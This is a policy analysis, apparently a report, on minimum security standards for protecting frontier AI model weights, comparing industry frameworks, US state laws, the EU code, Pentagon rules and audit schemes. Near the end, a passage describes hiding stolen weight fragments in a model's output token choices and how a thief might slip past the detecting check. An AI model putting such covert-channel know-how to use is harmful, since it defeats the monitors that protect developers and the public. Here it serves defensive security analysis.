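METR compared 12 frameworks and found measures to protect weights in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. This suggests that leaving weights unprotected would already fall below accepted practice. It doesn't establish how much protection is enough, because the 11 frameworks range from those that specify SL4 to those that only promise to prevent unauthorised access.

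The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has tried to describe what its members have in common. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* draws on their published policies and on discussions with their security experts. Together with the companies' own documents, it supports a short list of shared controls:

- Give people only the access to weights that they need.
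- Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit.
- Require at least two people to approve the most sensitive operations.
- Monitor staff accounts for unusual behaviour.
- Hire or train people to attack the system and report what they find.

This list usefully includes measures such as two-person approval, which is missing from even the high NIST control baseline. The Forum recommends it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they use it. A regulator that consulted the industry would probably meet little resistance to requiring any of the five measures.

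Most of the items are too vague for an inspector to tell whether a firm has breached them. The Forum is most specific about encryption, where it names AES-256 for stored files and version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The TLS recommendation may need revision, because engineers are adding protection against quantum computers to version 1.3 but not to 1.2. For a minimum baseline, the Forum suggests general standards such as the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list of basic measures for any organisation. It gives no numerical limit on how many people may copy the weights or how fast data may leave, and it warns that its recommendations may not suit every firm in every situation.

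Two developers could therefore both keep all five promises and still provide very different levels of protection. One might let 15 people copy the weights and cap outgoing data at 1 megabit a second, while the other might let 500 people copy them and cap outgoing data at 10 gigabits a second.

Of HSE's conditions, the shared commitments best meet the requirement to be current, because the companies revise them more often than NIST or RAND revises its lists. They do worst on outside recognition. Their scope also varies because each company chooses its own triggers, and nobody has published an industry-wide assessment of risk against cost. A regulator could fix the lack of detail fairly easily by asking each company for its actual limits, in confidence if necessary, and setting a minimum that the better companies already meet.

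Until then, a framework may be most useful as evidence about the company that wrote it. HSE lets an employer that has exceeded the recognised standard drop back to it, but model weights have no recognised standard. If a developer has said publicly that it encrypts every copy of its weights and requires two people to approve access, it can't easily claim later that either control was too expensive.

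## Laws, codes and bodies that could recognise a baseline

HSE can make a practice the minimum because it enforces a legal duty and courts take its view of good practice seriously. No organisation has quite the same role for model weights. Three US states require developers to disclose how they protect their weights and to follow the practices they disclose. The EU goes further and lists security measures that developers must adopt or match. The Pentagon is supposed to write requirements for companies that sell it AI.

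In this table, a floor means a minimum that someone other than the developer has set:

| Instrument | Floor or disclosure? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure, plus a duty to keep to the developer's own framework | Large developers |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Floor, with room for equivalents | Companies that sign it; others must show that they meet the law another way |
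| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Floor, once the Pentagon has written it | Companies that supply AI to the Pentagon |
| Executive Order 14409 | Neither | Nobody, though developers may volunteer |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Neither, though it calls for internal controls and audits | Nobody, though six companies have signed it |

### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

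California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, generally tracks both laws but adds a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

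The Illinois law applies in full to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the framework, including the security of unreleased weights and how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". California's law contains the same phrase.

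Neither law names a standard or requires a developer to adopt one. If NIST finished its overlay for AI developers, a developer would have to consider it when describing its approach, but could decide not to follow it. A developer could also state that 500 employees may copy its weights, and it would comply as long as it kept to that number.

Besides requiring publication, the laws make a company's voluntary promises enforceable. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the company can change its promises, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

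This gives developers a reason to be vague. If a framework limits copying to 20 people, the attorney general can seek a penalty when there are 21, but a violation is much harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate access controls". The previous section criticised company frameworks because most of their commitments lack numbers, and these laws could make that problem worse.

The reporting rules also do not always cover theft itself. In the Illinois Senate's version, unauthorised access to or removal of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The company then has 72 hours to report it. California uses the same definition but allows 15 days. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident under this definition. A British nuclear firm must report even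 an attempted theft of sensitive information within 24 hours. Prompt reports of actual and attempted thefts would give a regulator some of the evidence about likelihood that any cost-benefit calculation now lacks.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Under the Illinois law, large developers must start publishing frameworks on 1 January 2028, when the audits also begin. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

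The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. This would suit details of weight security, since an auditor could check a confidential limit on outgoing data without revealing it to attackers.

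The audit mainly tests whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain any material departures. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether a criminal group could steal the weights, so a developer with modest commitments and excellent records could get a good report.

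Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Senate's version lets state officials request the report, but the developer may redact material to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the actual limits. A firm that audited several developers could learn which controls were normal in the industry, but confidentiality rules might prevent it from telling a regulator.

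From January 2029, the state agency that administers the law must publish a yearly report on incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. It could recommend a minimum standard for securing model weights, although the legislature would have to enact it.

The agency also has a limited power to recognise standards. It can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets certain conditions, and a developer can then choose to comply with the federal rules instead of the state's. A developer that made this choice and broke the federal rules would violate the Illinois law. This power resembles HSE's recognition of another body's standard, but the federal document would need rules comparable to the state's on catastrophic risk, incident reporting and independent audits, so a federal standard that covered only the security of weights would not qualify.

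The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 called for reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. This was closer to the British approach, since a court would probably have looked at industry standards and practice to decide what was reasonable, much as English courts do. In December 2025, however, the governor and legislators agreed to rewrite the bill along Californian lines.

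### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this requirement.

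Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer first names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. A March 2025 draft required security that met at least the goal of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version dropped the reference to RAND, so a developer has more room to decide how capable it assumes criminal attackers are and whether to expect attacks by a state.

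The code then lists security objectives with a measure for each. The main ones for weights are:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | Keep a secure register of all devices and places that store weights |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys in secure hardware |
| Protect weights in use | Use confidential computing where appropriate |
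| Restrict access | Authorise only the people and software that need it, and audit access at least every six months |
| Make copying harder | Strengthen the software that can reach the weights, for example by limiting its output rate |
| Reduce insider threats | Check the backgrounds of people who can read or change the weights |
| Find weaknesses | Commission outside security reviews and carry out simulated attacks |

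This list is longer and more specific than the one the leading companies share, and it includes the inventory of copies needed to spot a forgotten checkpoint. But it does not specify two of the most important numbers, which are how many people may access the weights directly and how fast data may leave.

A developer may depart from a listed measure if an alternative achieves the same objective, which is close to HSE's rule of equivalence. For example, a company whose older chips do not support confidential computing could run the model on a locked-down network with strict output limits, but it would have to show that these also prevented unauthorised access during use. The cost of new chips would not by itself excuse the company from meeting the objective.

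The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief has little reason to steal such a model, so this exemption is better than those in some company frameworks, which depend on how well competitors protect their models.

The EU code's legal standing is similar, but not identical, to that of a British approved code. An AI developer that doesn't follow the EU code must show the Commission an adequate alternative, much as a British firm that departs from an approved code must justify itself in court.

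However, following the code protects a developer less than following an approved code protects a British firm. Under the AI Act, a developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only following a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The code is meant to be used until such a standard exists.

Unlike the candidates in the earlier sections, the code has been recognised by a regulator for this purpose. The Commission and the board of EU member states both judged it adequate in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing the duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion,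 the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

The code still doesn't meet some of HSE's conditions. Its drafters consulted widely, but they published no estimates of how much each measure would cost or reduce the risk. Developers also still have some choice over which attackers to defend against. Even so, a developer that has signed the code has already accepted a list of controls written by somebody else.

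### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

The US government could set a baseline through its purchasing. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires and to make contractors follow it. The section expressly covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods behind a model. It also covers companies that store or host the systems.

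The framework must focus on the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most skilled attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Privately owned weights would then get some of the security described in the section on accreditation through a contract, without the government having to classify them.

However, the section applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires and their associated components. If a company sold the Pentagon one model and kept a stronger one for its own research, the stronger model would probably not be covered unless it was part of the system's development or deployment.

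Section 1513 also treats cost differently from HSE. The Secretary must tailor requirements narrowly to each technology, aim to minimise their costs and maximise their benefits, and weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the reduction in security risk. A cost need not be grossly disproportionate to rule out a control, so a limit on outgoing data that delayed a model by two months could be left out of the minimum.

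HSE also considers cost before it recognises a practice, so a cost-benefit test at the drafting stage is not a fault in itself. It could even fill a gap, since neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force published the costs of its measures. But the Secretary must also allow for trade-offs between competing requirements. If officials made these trade-offs again for each contract, they would repeatedly reconsider the minimum because of cost.

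Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework, as Crowell & Moring explained in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress did require a progress update by 16 June 2026, but it goes to congressional committees and doesn't have to be public. A neighbouring section called for a review of how the Pentagon secures its own AI, with findings due by 31 August.

The section also requires the new rules to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect certain sensitive information. Its middle level uses the NIST requirements for contractors that RAND includes in SL3. A certificate at that middle level would therefore cover some of the ordinary protections in SL3, but not RAND's measures designed for weights.

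The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July and began a review intended to reduce the burden on contractors while preserving cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have made much wider use of outside assessors. The proposed AI framework is therefore tied to a certification scheme that the Pentagon may change substantially.

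Requirements under section 1513 could take years to reach contractors even without that problem. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act, which became law in December 2019, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the section 1513 requirements would arrive in late 2031. Crowell & Moring still expect the Pentagon's purchasing power to influence security standards in the wider market, so developers might adopt some of the requirements earlier or apply them to models they don't sell to the military.

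Another provision could help supply the missing description of the attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA knows more about such attackers than a company or standards body. Its guidance would not bind developers by itself, but the Pentagon could write parts of it into contracts.

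### What Executive Order 14409 sets

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process. It calls for appropriate security during the government's access, but does not set a minimum for how developers protect their own weights. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the order left the details, including safeguards for weights, to the implementation process.

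Those details are still hard to judge. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it. The framework might contain good security rules, but outside auditors can't test a developer against rules they haven't seen.

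Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the Mondaq commentary suggests that developers may find it hard to refuse. If so, the government could make good security a condition of taking part. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme can leave gaps if major developers stay out or the definition of a covered model is too narrow. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

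The order does provide a government process for deciding which models are especially dangerous, which a baseline needs and RAND's security levels lack. A regulator could use it to require SL3 for every covered frontier model, for instance, without letting developers decide whether their own models qualified. But the order's test covers only hacking ability, so the regulator would need another test for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

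A related memorandum, signed three days later, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing, research and technical support. Such help would make the higher security levels easier to reach, but it wouldn't determine which level a developer must meet.

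### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a further agreement on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls cover models' dangerous abilities and behaviour, including attempts to hack other systems. Mascellino mentions no requirement to protect weights from theft.

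The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In early December, the companies agreed with the administration on deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

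The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If these covered weight security, they could count as industry-consensus best practices, which state law would require developers to address in their frameworks, even though companies with that duty had written them.

### RAND's models for enforcing security

Several proposals would give someone clearer authority over AI security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is a separate RAND study from the one that defined the security levels. It examined seven American schemes for enforcing security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a successful scheme needs a capable organisation in charge, security requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for firms that don't comply. When one of these is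 weak, gaps in security become more common.

By that measure, Illinois has checks and penalties but no security requirements of its own. Section 1513 should eventually produce requirements, but the checks are uncertain while the Pentagon reviews CMMC. The EU has some version of all four.

Mitch and colleagues outline three possible schemes and a fourth option without formal enforcement. The ratings are theirs:

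| Approach | Who would run it | Who would be covered | Likely security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Developers that supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other interested parties | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
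| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Developers that choose to take part | Low | Low |

The compulsory scheme would most resemble HSE's. Congress would give the regulator power to set requirements, inspect developers and impose penalties. The regulator would first prescribe a common set of controls, which Mitch and colleagues suggest could roughly match SL3. For the most powerful models, it would also require outcomes consistent with SL3 and SL4, such as preventing a sophisticated state attacker from removing the weights, and let developers decide how to achieve them.

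The NSA or the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, could test the highest-risk developers by attacking their systems. A developer that failed might have 30 days to fix a critical weakness. If it didn't, the regulator could impose fines or stop it from training or deploying a model. For protecting weights, these powers would matter more than a penalty after a theft.

The proposed tiers depend on the computing power used for training, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. This is simple to check but could soon miss dangerous models. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving about every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take one eighth of that in two years. The new model would fall into the middle tier, even though it would be just as useful to a thief. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly or test what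 models can do.

Mitch and colleagues also want requirements to reflect a company's operational capacity as well as its risk. Small defence contractors often struggle to afford to comply with the government's security rules, and some leave the market. HSE's rule makes no allowance for a firm's size.

The federal approval scheme could start sooner, because the White House budget office could create it without a new act of Congress. It would also close a gap in current purchasing. Agencies can already use leading models through approved cloud services, but that approval doesn't require the full set of controls on the developer's own research systems. A thief could steal the same weights from those systems instead of from the well-protected government copy. The main weakness is that a developer could avoid the scheme by not selling to federal agencies.

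An industry consortium would know more about what researchers can work with, and companies might follow its rules more willingly. But it would have little power over a company that refused to join. Mitch and colleagues found that even industry-run schemes in other fields, such as security standards for the electricity grid, depended on powers authorised by government. The Frontier Model Forum could become such a consortium, but it would need either government backing or customers willing to reject uncertified developers.

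### Confidence in an audit

Any of these schemes would need to specify how thoroughly an auditor should check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These grade how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions, whereas RAND's levels describe how strong an attacker the security can withstand. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a developer had reached only SL1, while a brief audit that relied on the developer's own statements could not establish that a developer had reached SL4, even if it had.

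| Assurance level | Typical length | What the audit can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps in safeguards and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, and basic security failures | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
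| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues think that every frontier developer should start with AAL-1 and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. For weight security, AAL-1 looks too weak. An auditor at that level typically spends a few weeks on one AI system and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. If the company had a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights, the auditor could miss that staff ignore it. At AAL-2, an auditor could interview staff, examine past decisions and check whether people followed the rule.

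Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor and that the sampled areas are representative. The auditor could miss an unrecorded copy of the weights on a server outside the sample. AAL-3 would address much of this through continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They were uncertain about both dates.

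The Illinois law doesn't specify an assurance level. Its rules on access could support an AAL-2 audit, but its requirement to test compliance each year might also produce a much more superficial check. The first fine for skipping the audit can't exceed $1 million, which is about the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, though they call their estimates very uncertain. A company might still commission such an audit to protect its reputation, but the fine alone gives it little financial reason to.

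It also matters who pays the auditor. Illinois lets the developer pay, as companies usually do. Brundage and colleagues would allow this at the lower levels, with safeguards such as a waiting period before an auditor can take a job at the company. At AAL-3, they would require someone else to pay, because an auditor that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to criticise it.

They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The body would judge only the quality of audits, so someone would still have to write the security standard for protecting weights. A specialist body could similarly draft that standard and revise it quickly, while a public authority decided whether it was good enough to become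 the minimum, as HSE does with industry guidance.

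## A worked example of the two steps

This hypothetical example shows how much can depend on whether a regulator includes one control in the baseline. An AI developer has a two-terabyte model that its researchers use every day, and about 400 gigabytes of output leave its protected systems daily. The developer is deciding whether to install hardware that caps all outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day.

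A thief might compress the weights to 500 gigabytes. The thief could send that copy over an uncapped 10-gigabit connection in about seven minutes. Sending it under the cap would take 50 days, which gives staff time to notice.

Assume that the cap would cost $40 million a year and that a theft would do $2 billion of harm to other people. Both figures are invented, and so are the other prices and probabilities in the example. The yearly benefit is the harm multiplied by the reduction in the yearly chance of theft:

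| Reduction in yearly chance of theft | Benefit a year | Cost ÷ benefit | At a factor of 3 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $10 million | 4 | May refuse the cap | Must install it |
| 2 percentage points | $40 million | 1 | Must install it | Must install it |

The factor of 3 is John Locke's upper figure for risks to workers. A theft would mainly harm the public, but using his factor of 2 for low risks to the public would not change the results here.

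### How often will anyone try?

The developer could hire outsiders to attack its systems with and without the cap, and might find that the cap lowers an attacker's chance of success from 25 to 5 per cent. But it can't test how often somebody will make a serious attempt. One attempt every 40 years, on average, gives the reduction of 0.5 percentage points, and one every ten years gives 2 points. The hardware and the test results are the same in both cases, so the decision at a factor of 3 depends on a guess about how often attackers will try.

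HSE advises firms to run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the answer changes. It particularly wants this from a firm that is using the calculation to argue that a measure is not reasonably practicable. Here is the ratio of cost to benefit when the developer varies both the frequency of attempts and the harm:

| Serious attempts | Harm of $500 million | Harm of $2 billion | Harm of $10 billion |
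|---|---|---|---|
| One every 200 years | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| One every 40 years | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| One every 10 years | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The highest ratio is 400 times the lowest, so the assumptions matter more than whether the factor is 3 or 10. HSE considers a cost-benefit analysis more useful when its result is robust, and this result is not.

The developer can get more out of the formula by asking how large the reduction must be before it has to install the cap. The answer is the cost divided by the harm and the disproportion factor:

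**$40 million ÷ ($2 billion × D)**

At a factor of 10, this is 0.2 percentage points, or one serious attempt a century. At a factor of 3, it is about 0.67 points, or one attempt every 30 years. The developer has to defend the claim that attempts are rarer than that, which is easier to judge than an exact probability. Given RAND's estimate of how many operations a top cyber power can run each year, the developer of a leading model would have trouble defending either claim, though both might be reasonable for a model that few people want to steal.

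### Which costs and harms count

The $40 million is a yearly average. Suppose the hardware costs $60 million at the start and $30 million a year to run for five years, including the profit lost to slower research. HSE would discount later costs at the Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent a year, add everything up and divide by five, which gives about $40 million.

HSE uses a lower effective rate of 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits, because it expects people to value them more as living standards rise. It is unclear whether the lower rate should apply to the harm from a theft, but the choice makes little difference over five years. Discounting the benefits raises the ratio from 4 to about 4.1 at the lower rate and about 4.3 at the higher one.

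ONR warns against inflating costs. If a measure only extends a planned shutdown, the firm may count only the cost of the extension. A developer might install the cap during a ten-day shutdown for new chips, extending it by two days. If an idle cluster costs $100,000 an hour, the developer can count $4.8 million for the two extra days, not the $28.8 million for all twelve.

The developer can count only the costs it bears itself. If customers wait longer for answers, it could include the sales it loses as a result, but not the value of the customers' time.

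A theft might also cost the developer $400 million in lost business, and cutting the chance of theft by 0.5 percentage points would save it an average of $2 million a year. Under HSE's principles, that saving comes off the cost, so the ratio falls from 4 to 3.8. A withdrawn HSE circular on chemical accidents instead listed loss of asset value among the possible benefits, which would lower the ratio to 3.3. HSE's current approach makes more sense here because counting the company's own loss as a benefit gives it the same extra weight as harm to the public, and the company already has a good reason to avoid that loss.

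On the other side of the calculation, ONR includes clean-up and wider social and economic harm outside the site, and HSE includes the cost of actions such as evacuation. After a theft, the equivalents might be restoring a hospital's computers and moving its patients. ONR excludes risks outside a firm's control or influence. A developer can influence a thief's later crimes by keeping the weights secure, so those crimes should count, even though the developer might argue that they are outside its control. Leaving them out would remove most of the harm that makes the weights worth protecting.

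The $2 billion is also partly a guess. It could represent a one-in-ten chance that the thief causes $20 billion of damage. If the chance were four in ten, the expected harm would be $8 billion, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 1 even with the same estimated frequency of attempts.

A developer may also argue that slower research would help a rival country. ONR currently leaves out national considerations such as defence because it has no authority to judge them. But the UK government's response to the Taskforce promises a law that would let ONR consider national security, climate and growth. For model weights, national security could support either side, since a rival country might also steal them.

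### Factors meant for deaths and injuries

Locke proposed the disproportion factors for physical danger to workers and the public, not for theft. Much of the benefit in those calculations comes from preventing deaths. Regulators have a standard monetary value for preventing a death, which HSE's withdrawn circular put at about £1.65 million in 2008, but there is no standard value for preventing the theft of an AI model.

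It is also hard to say whether a theft counts as a low or a high risk. Even if a stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people, the yearly risk to any one person might be tiny, which suggests a factor of 2. But the possible death toll from one event suggests a factor closer to 10. HSE considers both but gives no formula for combining them. The withdrawn circular suggested raising the factor from 1 to perhaps 10 as the risk increased, but said it was still unclear how the factor should rise. It also allowed a higher factor near hospitals, or where many children or elderly people lived.

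The factor could also fall if the law adopted the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's test of plain proportionality. That test specifies no factor, but if it meant one close to 1, the developer could refuse the cap unless the cap reduced the yearly chance of theft by about 2 percentage points.

These factors can therefore illustrate how the method works, but a regulator applying the method to model weights would have to choose and justify its own factors.

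### If the baseline includes the cap

Now assume that a regulator has recognised a baseline that includes the 10-gigabyte cap. The developer can't use any of these calculations to refuse the cap. Even if serious attempts came only once every 200 years and the cap cost 20 times its benefit, the developer would have to install it or prove that an alternative was equivalent.

It could still argue that the cap was not relevant to a particular model. An attacker could extract a 20-gigabyte model in two days under the same limit, so that model would need other controls, as Thiergart and colleagues accept.

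For the two-terabyte model, the developer might propose checking the model's responses instead. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied a thief who controls the server running a model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by changing some of the model's word choices. A separate server can rerun the model with the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices, and look for words that the model was unlikely to choose. Small differences between computers also change a few words, so the check has to allow for some variation, and a careful thief can hide data within that variation.

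In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic available for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic from about one day to more than 200.

To show that this check was equivalent to the cap, the developer would have to prove six things:

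1. **The same attackers.** The check works against everyone the cap should stop, including an intruder with an administrator's password.
2. **The same routes.** It covers every connection that the cap would limit, including backups and maintenance links.
3. **No faster theft.** On all routes combined, a thief would need at least 50 days to remove the 500-gigabyte copy.
4. **The same independence.** It still slows the thief if other defences have failed and nobody has noticed the attack.
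5. **No greater risk elsewhere.** The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer must show that this copy doesn't create an easier target.
6. **Lasting evidence.** Outside testers have tried to defeat the check on the developer's own systems, and they will repeat the tests when those systems change.

If the check worked as well on this developer's model as it did in the tests, a thief could hide at most 2 gigabytes in the 400 gigabytes of daily output. Stealing the compressed copy would then take at least 250 days, compared with 50 under the cap, and the developer could keep sending out all its normal output.

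It doesn't cover every route, because it examines only the model's responses. A thief who copied the files through a maintenance link would avoid it. A limit on all outgoing data would cover such links too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, whatever method they use. The developer might close off the unchecked routes by physically removing every other outgoing connection. It would also need to protect the checking server from anyone who had taken over the main server, since the guarantee depends on the checking server being trustworthy.

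The developer is comparing two defences against the same attackers, so it doesn't need to estimate how often thieves will attack. It can measure how long a theft would take under each defence. That makes equivalence easier to prove for this control than for staff vetting, where nobody can measure how much vetting would delay a bribe.

### If the baseline leaves the cap out

If a regulator adopted the high NIST control baseline unchanged, the developer would first have to meet it in full. The cap is not in that baseline, so the developer would then consider it as a further measure, and cost would matter at this step. If the developer estimates one serious attempt every 40 years and uses a factor of 3, it need not install the cap, but a competitor with an identical model that estimates one attempt every ten years must.

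Besides doing this calculation, the developer still has to look for cheaper ways to achieve the same result. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that a less capable model could write the full text outside the protected systems, while the most capable model answered its questions in a few bits each. If a design like this cut the cap's cost to $20 million a year, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2, and the developer would have to install the cap even at a factor of 3.

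A looser cap is another option, but the order in which the developer considers the options can change the answer:

| Step | Extra cost a year | Reduction in yearly chance of theft | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no cap to 40 gigabytes a day | $10 million | 0.4 points | 1.25 |
| From 40 to 10 gigabytes a day | $30 million | 0.1 points | 15 |
| From no cap straight to 10 gigabytes a day | $40 million | 0.5 points | 4 |

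At a factor of 10, a developer with no cap would have to install the strict one, because it costs only 4 times its benefit. If the developer installed the loose cap first and repeated the calculation a year later, the strict cap would cost 15 times its extra benefit, and the developer could refuse to install it. HSE tells firms to start the calculation from their current situation, which seems to allow this manoeuvre. ONR's advice to begin with the safest option makes it harder, since the developer would have to explain why it had not chosen the strict cap at the start.

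### A data centre that already exists

The developer also has an older data centre, where outgoing traffic uses dozens of connections. Engineers would need 18 months to consolidate them into a few capped links. Even if the baseline includes the cap, HSE's allowance for existing plant makes cost and time relevant again, but it doesn't entitle the developer to do nothing.

ONR notes that a quick, simple option can sometimes reduce the risk while a firm prepares a better one. The developer's plan might look like this:

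| Deadline | Measure | Most data that can leave in a day | Time to remove the 500-gigabyte copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Unplug unused connections and limit the rest with software | 500 gigabytes | 1 day |
| Six months | Put hardware limits on the remaining connections | 40 gigabytes | 12.5 days |
| 18 months | Finish the full cap | 10 gigabytes | 50 days |

The first measure is weak because an intruder with an administrator's password might switch off the software limit. For those first six months, the developer could also move its most capable model to the new data centre, delete spare copies of the weights and have staff watch outgoing traffic around the clock.

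ONR does not generally accept a short duration as the only justification for a temporary risk, so the developer would have to explain why the work needs 18 months. If the full cap would reduce the yearly chance of theft by 0.5 percentage points, then by the same formula, finishing six months earlier would avoid about $5 million of expected harm, assuming no interim protection. At a factor of 10, the developer should be willing to spend up to $50 million on extra engineers or faster deliveries to save that time. That amount falls once the interim limits are working, because less of the risk remains.

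The developer might instead argue that the old site will close in two years. A $100 million refit would then cost $50 million for each remaining year, compared with $10 million if the site had ten years left. If the benefit is $10 million a year, the ratio of cost to benefit before discounting is 5 with two years left and 1 with ten. At a factor of 3, the developer could refuse the refit for the site with two years left, but only if the closing date were irrevocable. Otherwise, it might later find the old chips too useful to switch off, and would have avoided the refit on a false assumption.

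The plan also needs a consequence for missing a deadline. Under ONR's rule for intolerable risks, the developer would have to stop using the old site, because its new data centre is a safer alternative. A regulator could similarly require the developer to remove the weights from the old site if the full cap wasn't working after 18 months, and forbid it from loading a more capable model there in the meantime.
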